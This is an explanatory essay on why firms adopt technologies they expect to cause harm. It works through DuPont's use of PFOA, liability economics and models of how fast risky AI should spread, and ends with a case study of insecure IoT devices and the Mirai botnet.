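# Why firms adopt technologies they expect to cause serious harm

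## The decision to adopt a technology expected to cause harm

Firms sometimes build, sell or install a technology that they expect to cause serious harm. Chemical companies and car makers have done this, and some companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) warn publicly about the dangers of their own products. Economists, lawyers and organisational researchers offer several explanations. Part of the damage falls on people outside the firm. A firm that holds back may lose business to one that does not. Insurance may cover some of the loss, firms that would all prefer restraint may fail to agree on it, and warnings may weaken as they pass up an organisation. Several of these causes can affect the same decision, so it helps to start by examining one decision in detail.

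The American chemical company DuPont used a substance called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, from 1951 to 2013. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed what the company knew from internal documents disclosed in lawsuits. By the early 1980s DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981, after a study linked it to birth defects in rats, the company monitored seven babies of women who had worked with it. Two had eye and nostril defects, and DuPont moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the company's West Virginia plant and found PFOA in it.

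In May 1984 the heads of DuPont's business units met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, continue with equipment to cut emissions, or continue without it. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They chose to continue without the equipment, and the company more than doubled production. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which Shapira and Zingales value at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate the health damage at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the nearest water districts.

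Adoption means a firm's decision to use, sell or release a technology when it could have waited or refused. A developer builds and releases the technology, and an adopting firm uses it in its own business. DuPont was an adopting firm while it bought PFOA from 3M, but it began making the chemical itself when 3M decided in the early 2000s to phase it out. The distinction matters because both kinds of firm can contribute to a harm without either being held responsible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that victims of AI harms may struggle to trace them to any one design choice, because model developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed. An external loss is the part of a harm that falls on people other than the firm whose decision helped to cause it. The illnesses around the West Virginia plant were external losses until,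 decades later, litigation made DuPont pay some of the cost.

### What it means to expect harm

In the strongest sense, a firm expects harm when it thinks the harm is likely. DuPont nearly meets this definition. Its scientists had no doubt that the chemical was toxic and would stay in people's bodies, but they did not know how much illness it would cause, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear evidence that senior managers consciously decided to hurt anyone.

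A firm may instead think a disaster is possible but unlikely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a simple cost-benefit analysis of deploying an AI system, and argues that some actors may knowingly run a real risk of losses as bad as their own death if competition is fierce enough or the potential gain is large enough. Even a 2% chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $200 million. The risk also grows with the number of firms. If ten firms each add an independent 2% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%.

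When a firm is said to expect harm, often only some of its staff expect it. The write-up of DuPont's 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA posed no health hazard at low, long-term exposure, and it left out details that people elsewhere in the company knew. The decision depends on the estimate of harm that reaches the people making it, which can be far lower than the estimate of the people who know most.

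A firm that publicly warns of harm may be sincere, or it may be trying to win attention or shape regulation. Either way, the warning does not show what odds its managers use when they plan. A firm's silence does not show that it is unworried, either. DuPont told neither the authorities nor its neighbours about the birth defects while it was moving its own workers out of the way, and that precaution is far better evidence of what the company believed than its silence.

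### The decision rule

Five quantities are enough for a first model of the choice:

- B is the firm's own gain from adopting.
- L is what the firm loses if its rivals adopt and it does not.
- Δp is the rise in the probability of harm that the firm's own adoption causes.
- H is the total harm, to everyone, if it happens.
- s is the share of H that the firm would pay.

The firm adopts when

B + L > Δp · s · H

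Society's test weighs the gains to everyone against Δp · H, without the factor s that reduces the harm in the firm's test. L also mostly drops out, because another firm gains the business that one loses.

The rule assumes that the firm cares only about expected money, so a 2% chance of losing $500 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million. Shapira and Zingales make the same assumption about DuPont, reasoning that shareholders who spread their money over many companies can treat risk this way. Managers need not actually do this calculation for the rule to show which considerations push them toward or away from adopting a technology.

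A hypothetical firm with $500 million in assets could install a technology worth $6 million to it. If rivals install the technology and the firm does not, it loses $20 million. Its own adoption raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by two percentage points. Since the firm cannot pay out more than it owns, it would cover at most $500 million of the $10 billion, so s, the share of the harm it covers, is 5%.

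| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gain from adopting (B) | $6 million |
| Loss if only rivals adopt (L) | $20 million |
| Expected loss to the firm (0.02 × 5% × $10 billion) | $10 million |
| Expected loss to society (0.02 × $10 billion) | $200 million |

Without rivals, the firm declines to adopt the technology because $6 million is less than $10 million. With rivals, it adopts because $26 million is more than $10 million. Adoption is bad for society in both cases, since a gain of $6 million does not justify an expected loss of $200 million. The example assumes that customers gain nothing, which is a large simplification.

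A small loss to rivals, anything above $4 million, would make the firm adopt the technology. A firm alone in its market would refuse if it had to pay for more than 3% of the harm, but competition would raise that threshold to 13%.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) treat the s term more fully in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). In their model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes people more confident that it won't. If the disaster comes, some sectors cannot switch back. A planner acting for society switches a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. That loss depends on the chance of disaster, the chance that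 the switch can't be reversed, and the lost output and damage that would follow. A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it pays for itself, so it switches too early, even without rivals.

Acemoglu and Lensman also show that the wrong sectors may adopt first. If the sectors that do the most damage bear the least of it, firms adopt in the reverse of the order a planner would choose. Their illustration is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for a social media platform. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models AI and data breaches, expresses the same gap by treating outsiders' loss as a multiple of the firm's own. In those terms, the firm in the example leaves outsiders with nineteen dollars of loss for every dollar it bears.

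The rule also fits DuPont when applied to the executives' decision not to buy the incinerator. That decision saved $18.8 million, which is B. The company eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums to 1984 at the interest rate of the time, 9.8%, and get about $100 million. An executive thinking only of shareholders would therefore skip the incinerator if the chance of being caught seemed lower than 19%. At 19%, the company would have expected to pay about 5% of the health damage, the same share as the much smaller firm in the example.

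Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim to, but they make a good case that the odds looked low. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties in 1991 to chemical companies that disclosed unreported risks, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. The 19% figure is less certain because it depends on the high interest rates of 1984. At a lower rate, payments far in the future would count for more and the break-even odds would fall.

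### Two innocent explanations

Adopting a dangerous technology may benefit society more than it harms it. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises a working paper in which William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War kept only about 2.2% of the total gains from their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices. If the $6 million in the example were 2.2% of the total gain, the whole gain would be about $273 million. That is more than the expected harm of $200 million, so society ought to welcome the adoption, even though the simple version of the example implies the opposite. Nordhaus's figure is an average for innovators over half a century, and a firm that installs someone else's technology may keep a larger share of the gain. Even so, leaving customers' gains out of the calculation requires a justification.

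Large benefits can justify adopting a harmful technology without justifying the refusal of a cheap precaution. DuPont's use of PFOA to make Teflon is an example. Shapira and Zingales count customers' gains as zero, and even then the profits, about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars, exceeded their estimate of the health damage. That estimate is deliberately low, since it leaves out damage to the environment and to anyone outside six water districts, but on these figures alone DuPont had a respectable case for continuing to use PFOA. It had no such case for refusing to install an incinerator, which would have prevented most of a $369 million harm for $18.8 million. Customers would have had their frying pans either way, so their gains don't affect that comparison.

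The other innocent explanation is that the firm does not believe the warning. Warnings are sometimes wrong, and a firm that dropped a product after every warning would drop many safe ones. It is hard to establish how often warnings are wrong. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight.

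Hansen and Tickner found four false positives among 88 cases, which should make a manager slower to dismiss a warning, especially as the cases came from people looking for false alarms. But they counted a false positive only where a regulator had acted and later science showed with high confidence that the risk was absent, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings in general prove wrong. The claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism falls outside their count because no regulator acted on it, and a vaccine maker who disbelieved it would have been right.

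Disbelief lowers managers' estimate of Δp, the risk their adoption adds. If the managers in the example think they add one percentage point of risk instead of two, their expected loss falls to $5 million and they adopt even without rivals. Whether their disbelief is innocent depends a good deal on what they did to check it. DuPont's executives faced real uncertainty in 1984, but the company chose not to pay for the studies that would have reduced it.

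### Which term each mechanism changes

Anything that lets a firm avoid paying for part of the damage lowers s. The firm in the example is judgment-proof, meaning its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. If it owned $10 billion and had to pay in full, its expected loss would be $200 million and it would refuse to adopt the technology, with or without rivals. DuPont had the money to pay, but the long delay and the low odds of detection lowered its s too. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

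Even a firm that would lose everything can bear only part of the total harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms competing to deploy a technology that could ruin both. Each firm counts its own ruin in full, but a planner would count both firms' losses and so would wait for a larger prize before deploying.

Competition affects the decision through L. In a race, where each firm moves early for fear that a rival will move first, L can be much larger than everything else on the left side of the rule. If rivals agreed to hold back and all kept the agreement, L would fall to zero and the firm in the example would again refuse. When firms cannot reach such an agreement, or do not trust one another to keep it, L stays at $20 million. Rivals can also affect Δp. If they are going to cause the disaster anyway, one more adopter adds little to its probability,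 and each firm can tell itself, perhaps correctly, that its own restraint would achieve nothing.

Insurance lowers s, the share of the loss that the firm itself pays, and the premium comes out of B. If the premium rises with the risk the firm takes, the firm pays for the added danger; if it does not, the firm gets a smaller s cheaply. Reliance on a shared supplier or shared software raises H, because one failure then affects many firms at once. The way an organisation handles bad news changes decision-makers' estimates of Δp and H. At DuPont, the people who wanted to stop were better informed than those who made the decision, who had a very profitable business to protect.

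## Losses that fall on people outside the firm

The hypothetical firm bears 5% of the harm it may cause because it owns too little to pay for the rest. The example otherwise favours the victims, who know who hurt them, can prove it, and are paid at once. Real victims usually face more obstacles, and each one makes adoption look cheaper to the firm.

### Victims the firm never deals with

A firm has some reason to look after its workers and customers, because it needs them. People who merely live nearby give it no such reason. Before the 1984 meeting, DuPont had set very low limits on its employees' exposure to PFOA, and executives heard at the meeting that exposure in the plant was below those limits. In the memo that records the meeting, Shapira and Zingales found no safe level for the neighbours and no assurance that their exposure was below one. The neighbours could not press for either,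 because they did not know the chemical was in their water.

People outside the firm also have to work out what harmed them. That is hard with about 85,000 chemicals on the market, and DuPont made it harder by reporting PFOA to regulators under several different names. A company lawyer ran workshops for employees on what not to write down. When the company measured more PFOA near the plant than its own guideline of 1 part per billion allowed, it raised the guideline to 150. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives eventually decided to "do the study after we are sued".

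The truth came out largely by luck. A farming family whose cattle had died near a DuPont landfill found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. DuPont's own lawyer had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who were exposed but not yet ill sue for medical monitoring. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, and the resulting study of about 65,000 people linked PFOA to six diseases.

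Shapira and Zingales compare these events to four coin flips, which all come up heads about 6% of the time. They conclude that executives in 1984 can hardly have put the chance of detection above the 19% break-even level. The comparison goes a little too far, because 6% is the chance of this particular sequence of events. Another lawyer or a curious regulator might have found the same facts another way, so the chance that someone would catch DuPont was higher than 6%, though nobody can say by how much.

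Victims of AI, too, are likely to have trouble proving their claims. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American developer. If the chatbot gives false advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. The patient would also have to show how an opaque system produced the advice.

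### Payment that comes late

In the example, the firm's expected loss was $10 million. If the firm would pay only after twenty years and discounts future money at 8% a year, that loss is worth $10 million ÷ 1.08²⁰, or about $2.1 million, today. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone will trace the harm to the firm, the expected loss falls to about $1.1 million. The firm refused to adopt when it weighed its $6 million gain against a $10 million loss, but now it adopts even if it has no rivals.

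Delay weakens deterrence when the firm pays long after the harm occurs, but not when the harm is delayed as well. If the disaster is twenty years away, society can discount it too. At the same 8%, the expected loss to everyone falls from $200 million to $43 million, and the firm's share is still 5%.

DuPont's case is of the second kind. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution caused extra illness every year from 1984 to 2013, including about 21 additional cases of kidney cancer a year in the nearest water districts. DuPont made almost no payments until 2005. Discounted to 1984 at that year's interest rates, the roughly $470 million in penalties and settlements it agreed to in 2005 was worth about $66 million, and the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million. The 2017 settlement was much larger, but an executive in 1984 would have given it less than half as much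 weight.

A company would gain nothing by delaying payment for harm if it owed interest from the date of the harm at its own discount rate. Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning the rules on interest that builds up before a judgment and rewarding insiders who report pollution.

Delay also protected the people who made the decision. By the time the press reported the story, the managers of the 1980s had died, retired or otherwise avoided being mentioned. The 19% threshold leaves out damage to the company's reputation. Counting it would lower the threshold, so a somewhat smaller chance of detection would have justified the incinerator. Shapira and Zingales think reputation is a weak deterrent when harms are delayed, widely spread and uncertain. They chose DuPont partly because a respected company with a long-term outlook seemed an unlikely offender. Evidence from one company can show how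 such a decision makes financial sense, but not how often companies make it.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even when liability is prompt and certain, a firm can lose no more than it owns. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because either would take everything they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only the $100 million.

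In Shavell's model, an injurer spends x on care, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that causes a loss ℓ. Society does best when the injurer picks the level of care that minimises

x + p(x) · ℓ

Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. An injurer with assets y, smaller than ℓ, who cares only about expected money then minimises

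x + p(x) · y

The only difference is that the injurer's assets replace the victims' loss. Care therefore rises with the injurer's wealth, and an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

The other main rule is negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a $2,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%, preventing $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, an injurer with only $30,000 in assets would skip the precaution, because it lowers the injurer's expected liability by only $1,500. Under negligence, the same injurer would take the precaution, because doing so removes its entire expected liability of $3,000. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem reduces care less under negligence, provided that courts know what proper care is.

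That advantage does not apply to the decision whether to adopt. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing, even if the activity is so dangerous that nobody should undertake it. The firm in the example could follow every accepted precaution, expect to pay nothing, and install the technology for its $6 million gain. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10 million and, if it had no rivals, would not adopt. A legislator who worries about adoption rather than carelessness should prefer strict liability, even for firms that cannot pay in full.

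A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear.

### Subsidiaries and parent companies

Shavell treats the injurer's assets as given, but a company can partly choose how much to put at risk. Under limited liability, shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, even when the shareholder is another company. A rich parent company can therefore leave dangerous work to a subsidiary with few assets. Limited liability benefits ordinary investors by letting them spread their money over many companies without watching each one closely. This justification is weaker for a parent company, which already appoints the subsidiary's directors and approves its budgets.

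A US Supreme Court ruling made it possible to measure the effect. The 1980 law known as Superfund makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of about $43 million each. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In some regions, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In others, it usually owed nothing unless it had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent that had not abused the corporate form was liable only if it had operated the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parents more protection in regions that had used the broader tests and changed little elsewhere.

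Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They compared the change in emissions after the ruling at plants in the regions where parents gained protection with the change at plants elsewhere. They controlled for anything that affected all of a parent's plants, or all users of a given chemical, in a particular year. Their data, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each.

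Toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants over the next five years. At plants with publicly traded parent companies, it rose by about 17%. It did not rise at plants without a parent company, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes is unlikely to explain the increase.

The affected plants did not produce more or hire more people. They made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. DuPont made a similar choice when it kept its product and decided against the incinerator. The increase in pollution came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries, where a parent's protection is most likely to matter. The subsidiaries also became riskier borrowers, with the share that had a high-risk credit score rising by about one percentage point from an average of 4.3%.

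Investors may have noticed too. Parent companies with many plants in the affected regions gained about 1% in share value, relative to other parents, around the day the Supreme Court heard the case. Akey and Appel found no such gain around the day of the decision. They suggest that investors had already inferred the outcome from the justices' questions, which is plausible but hard to check.

Emissions rose 5% to 9% even though the ruling changed only one of the costs of polluting. Other federal rules on waste still applied, and a solvent subsidiary still had to pay for its own cleanups. Some of the increase may have come from weaker enforcement, since the regulator had less to gain from pursuing a nearly insolvent subsidiary once the parent was out of reach. The plants also reported their own emissions, though they faced penalties for false reports and not for high emissions. With these reservations,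 the study provides evidence, which DuPont's files cannot, that thousands of ordinary companies respond to the limit on what they can lose.

### How fast a risky technology should spread

To judge how much too early private firms adopt, one needs to know the right pace, and Acemoglu and Lensman calculate one for a technology that might prove disastrous. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a planner acting for society should switch a sector when

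N − O > μ · λ · η · [ O / (ρ − g) + (δ − 1) · N / (ρ − G) ]

N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss from never being able to switch back. It consists of the old output given up, which would have grown at rate g, and the damage in excess of the new output, which grows at rate G. Damage is δ times the new output, and ρ is society's discount rate.

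The right pace of adoption is gradual because the longer no disaster happens, the less likely it is that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that if so, it will arrive in twenty years on average. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after forty to about 3%. Sectors that would do little damage can adopt early, while the most dangerous ones should wait until a disaster looks unlikely. In their example, full adoption takes about forty years if output grows 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old.

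If output with the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption should take almost sixty years. Faster growth calls for a slower rollout in this model because the damage grows along with the output. With a discount rate of 4%, a stream of damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% is worth $71 today. If it grows at 3.8%, it is worth $500. Waiting also sacrifices less when growth is fast, because output far in the future is worth nearly as much as output now.

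The effect is this large because the growth rate is close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the two streams would be worth about $42 and $83, so the faster one would cost twice as much instead of seven times. Faster growth can also justify more adoption in the early years, before the slowdown sets in. The argument that a more powerful technology may call for more patience holds only if damage rises with capability and outweighs the benefits once disaster has struck. Both conditions seem reasonable for AI-assisted cyberattacks but are less obvious for an AI tool that sometimes gives a customer the wrong refund.

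Private firms follow the same inequality but replace δ with the part of the damage they would pay for. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm in the most dangerous sector causes damage worth five times its output but takes into account only about 2.2 times its output. It still adopts too early, even though it bears 45% of the damage, far more than the 5% in the running example.

The case for waiting depends on society learning about a technology's harms while it waits. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that in this model society learns simply because time passes, as if the technology were being tested in a laboratory. Some harms appear only when people use a technology widely. For example, a school cannot learn from laboratory tests how several years of using AI will change its pupils' habits. If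 use is the only way to learn about these harms, delaying adoption also delays the learning.

An example with invented numbers illustrates his argument. A technology brings $100 million of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $300 million of damage in each. On average it loses $5 million a period, so a planner who could learn nothing from trying it would reject it. If full adoption in the first period would reveal any harm, and the planner could then stop, the planner would accept an average loss of $5 million in the first period for a 65% chance of a safe $100 million in the second. If the planner values second-period gains at 90% of first-period gains, the trial is worth about $54 million on average.

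If adoption is irreversible, full adoption in the first period loses about $10 million on average over both periods, because the planner cannot act on what it learns. With these numbers, the planner does best to adopt at a little under half scale, which gains about $9 million on average. Gans finds that learning gives a planner who would otherwise adopt at once a reason to hold back only when adoption is hard to undo. This is a narrower case for delay than Acemoglu and Lensman's, though they assume that some sectors could not reverse adoption, and they leave learning through use as a question for later work.

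Learning by doing worked poorly in DuPont's case. PFOA does not break down, so nobody could undo its adoption, and the public learned almost nothing from more than thirty years of use because the company kept its findings to itself. In Gans's model, by contrast, the planner finds out about the harm by the next period and can act on it. His argument is strongest when failures are quick and visible and the firm cannot hide the evidence.

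### What liability can repair

The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for the harm they cause. In the example, strict liability does this well until the harm exceeds the firm's $500 million in assets. The table assumes that harm is always detected, that the firm pays promptly, and that the firm adds a fixed two percentage points to the risk.

| Total harm if disaster strikes | Expected loss to the firm | Expected loss to society |
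|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $500 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | $200 million |
| $100 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |

In the top row, a firm without rivals adopts the technology, and it should, because its $6 million gain exceeds the $5 million that everyone together expects to lose. In the second row it refuses, which is also correct. In the rows below that, the disaster can become twenty or two hundred times worse at no extra cost to the firm. If the firm has rivals and would also lose $20 million of business by refusing, it adopts in every row despite strict liability.

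Many recent proposals on AI would make it easier to win a lawsuit. In October 2026, Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Union has revised its Product Liability Directive but dropped a separate directive on AI liability. Tran describes a broader move towards presuming that an AI system was defective unless its maker shows otherwise, so that victims would not have to explain how an opaque model works.

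If victims have a 50% chance of proving their case, the firm in the example expects to pay $5 million and adopts the technology even without rivals. If their chance exceeds 60%, it refuses. But if payment is still twenty years away, even certain proof raises the expected loss to only $2.1 million, and the firm adopts anyway.

Other proposals would impose strict liability, which removes the need to prove carelessness. US law already applies it to activities classed as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, belongs in this class. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many people already insure themselves against injury, and they would in effect pay for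 the same cover twice if firms bought liability insurance and passed on the cost. His objection is strongest for common, moderate injuries that ordinary policies cover, and much weaker for a disaster that would exhaust the firm's assets and that few people's insurance would cover.

Neither easier proof nor strict liability raises the $500 million ceiling. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) outlines Weil's framework, which adds punitive damages for uninsurable risks. A court dealing with a smaller accident would also charge the firm for the catastrophe it had risked. Suppose the firm's technology also carries a 10% chance of a smaller accident that exposes the danger, and a court responds by taking everything the firm owns. That adds $50 million to the firm's expected loss, for a total of $60 million, and the firm refuses to adopt the technology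 even with rivals in the market. A probability of about 3.2% would bring the total to $26 million, where the firm breaks even.

Courts would find this hard to do. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and here they would have to ruin a firm largely for harm that did not happen. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues in a commentary that state courts can drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but concedes that the size of an unrealised catastrophe is very hard to estimate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also discusses the limits of after-the-fact liability and the policies that might fill the gaps.

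A group of US senators from both parties wants criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. If criminal liability reached individual managers, the firm's assets would no longer limit the penalty, because managers could go to prison. Someone would still have to trace the harm to a manager who had not yet retired, which nobody did at DuPont.

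Other remedies act before the harm occurs. Compulsory insurance or a bond would set aside money to cover it. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a tax on using the technology, equal to the expected damage that the firm would not otherwise pay for. In the example, the tax would be $190 million, which a firm with $500 million could afford but would not pay for a gain of $26 million. To set the tax correctly, a regulator would have to estimate the probability and size of a disaster in each sector before any accident had happened. Where that is too difficult, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and letting firms in other sectors choose freely.

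## Internet-connected devices with weak security

An internet-connected home security camera is a small computer that criminals can take over and use to attack strangers. When they do, the camera's maker and owner usually lose little or nothing. Researchers have measured some of the losses to others, and several governments have tried to make manufacturers prevent them, so the evidence doesn't come only from one company's files.

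### How the sale harms someone else

Some manufacturers give every unit of a camera or router the same username and password, which makes the device easier to set up and troubleshoot. They may also provide no software updates, or stop after a few years. A criminal can then log in over the internet with the factory password and install malicious software, while the device keeps working as before. A group of hijacked devices under one operator's control is called a botnet. The operator can order thousands of them to send traffic to one website until it stops responding, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

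Shoppers cannot tell from the box how secure a connected device is. Plum Consulting's *The economics of the security of consumer-grade IoT* (2019), written for the Internet Society, a non-profit, lists information asymmetries, where sellers know things about a product that buyers do not, among the causes of poor security. The Internet Society (2019) cites an analysis of ten common types of device, such as smart televisions and door locks, which found serious vulnerabilities in 70% of them. Buyers who cannot tell a secure camera from an insecure one choose on price, so a maker that spends more on security has trouble earning the money back.

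### Mirai

The best-documented case is the Mirai botnet, which appeared in August 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for probes from infected devices. The researchers could distinguish Mirai's probes from other traffic because they contained a number that would almost never occur by chance.

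Each device infected with Mirai tried random internet addresses in search of Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. When another device answered, Mirai tried ten combinations of username and password, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, Mirai sent the address and password to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware on the new device, which then began searching too. Mirai infected 834 devices in the first minute, about 11,000 in ten minutes and 64,500 in twenty hours. The number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 for much of the autumn and briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after new versions began exploiting a flaw in the remote management of some routers.

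Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could soon be infected again. A typical cheap camera with factory settings was infected after about three minutes online, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018), the website of journalist Brian Krebs.

On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of the earlier attacks on it. Akamai, which had protected the site for free, withdrew because the attack was affecting its paying customers. The site was down for nearly four days, until Google began protecting it.

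A month later an attack on Dyn, which helped direct internet users to the right servers, made it hard to reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues found that 71% of a sample of the attacking addresses belonged to devices they had seen carrying out Mirai's scans, so other machines may have taken part. They think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming networks that used Dyn's servers, including Sony's PlayStation network. If so, millions of people lost access to shops and news because somebody used devices those people did not own to attack another target.

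### Who paid for one attack

In *rIoT* (2018), Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the Krebs attack cost the owners of the hijacked devices. They infected several consumer devices with Mirai in a controlled setting and measured the extra electricity and internet traffic. From these measurements, they estimated a total cost of about $324,000 for the 24,000 devices in the attack, or $13.50 per device.

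Even that estimate is probably too high for most owners. LIFARS (2018), a security company, reports that the study put the cost at more than $4,000 an hour for internet traffic and about 42 cents an hour for electricity. Over the 77-hour attack, electricity for all 24,000 devices comes to about $32. Almost the whole estimate is therefore traffic, which owners with flat-rate internet connections would not be charged for. The researchers acknowledged this when Krebs asked them, but argued that internet providers would eventually pass the cost on to their customers.

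The other parties' costs were very different:

| Who | Total cost | Per hijacked device |
|---|---|---|
| The person who rented the botnet | A few hundred dollars | One or two cents |
| The devices' owners | $324,000 | $13.50, and often nothing |
| Akamai, if it had continued to protect the site | Millions of dollars | About $42 for each million |

The companies that made the cameras bore none of these costs. Akamai's figure is an estimate of what a defence would have cost, and it leaves out losses to Krebs and to people whose connections slowed down. But its order of magnitude is enough to show that a precaution costing $5 per camera would have been well worth it to society, even if the camera took part in only this one attack.

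Even a fully informed buyer would have had no financial reason to pay more for a secure camera. If the buyer thought an ordinary camera had a one in ten chance of taking part in such an attack, and each attack cost the owner $13.50, the secure camera would bring an expected saving of $1.35, well below the extra $5 it costs. Better information would help against dangers to the owner, such as a stranger watching through the camera, but it would give a self-interested buyer little reason to protect a website in another country.

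Victims could not easily recover their losses from the makers either. Even with scans of the whole internet, Antonakakis and colleagues could identify the type, model or maker of the device in only 31.5% of the responses they collected. The criminals were easier to pursue, and the three men who created Mirai pleaded guilty. But Krebs notes that many investigations of such attacks end because prosecutors cannot show enough financial damage, often $50,000 to $100,000, and an owner who has lost $13.50 is unlikely to come forward.

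A company that can fix an insecure device can act quickly when it bears the loss itself. In November 2016, an attempt to infect Deutsche Telekom customers' routers with Mirai knocked about 900,000 routers offline. The outage disrupted the company's own service, and it quickly patched the routers through their existing automatic update system, which many cheap cameras lack.

### What the makers knew

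DuPont's files show what its executives were told before they decided. For the device makers, the available evidence is the public warnings and how the companies responded to them.

Before 2016, a botnet called Carna had taken over about 420,000 devices by using default passwords. Another, BASHLITE, had used six common usernames and fourteen common passwords to take over devices for DDoS attacks, and Mirai's list included most of those usernames and passwords. A security engineer at a camera company could therefore have known that a shared password was dangerous. Antonakakis and colleagues write that makers of desktop software had spent two decades learning to defend against similar attacks.

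It became much harder for device makers to claim ignorance about shared passwords after September 2016, when Mirai's creators published the malware's code, including its password list. Any maker could check whether its own password was on the list, and researchers could match many of the entries to products from particular companies, including Dahua, Panasonic, Samsung, Toshiba and Xerox.

Nevertheless, in 2018 only 9.7% of the makers sampled by Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, had a public way for researchers to report a flaw. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) quotes a Copper Horse specialist who called the lack of one "pretty damning", "whether it is a conscious choice, or purely ignorance". Choice and ignorance are hard to separate here, because a company with no public way to report flaws will hear about fewer of them.

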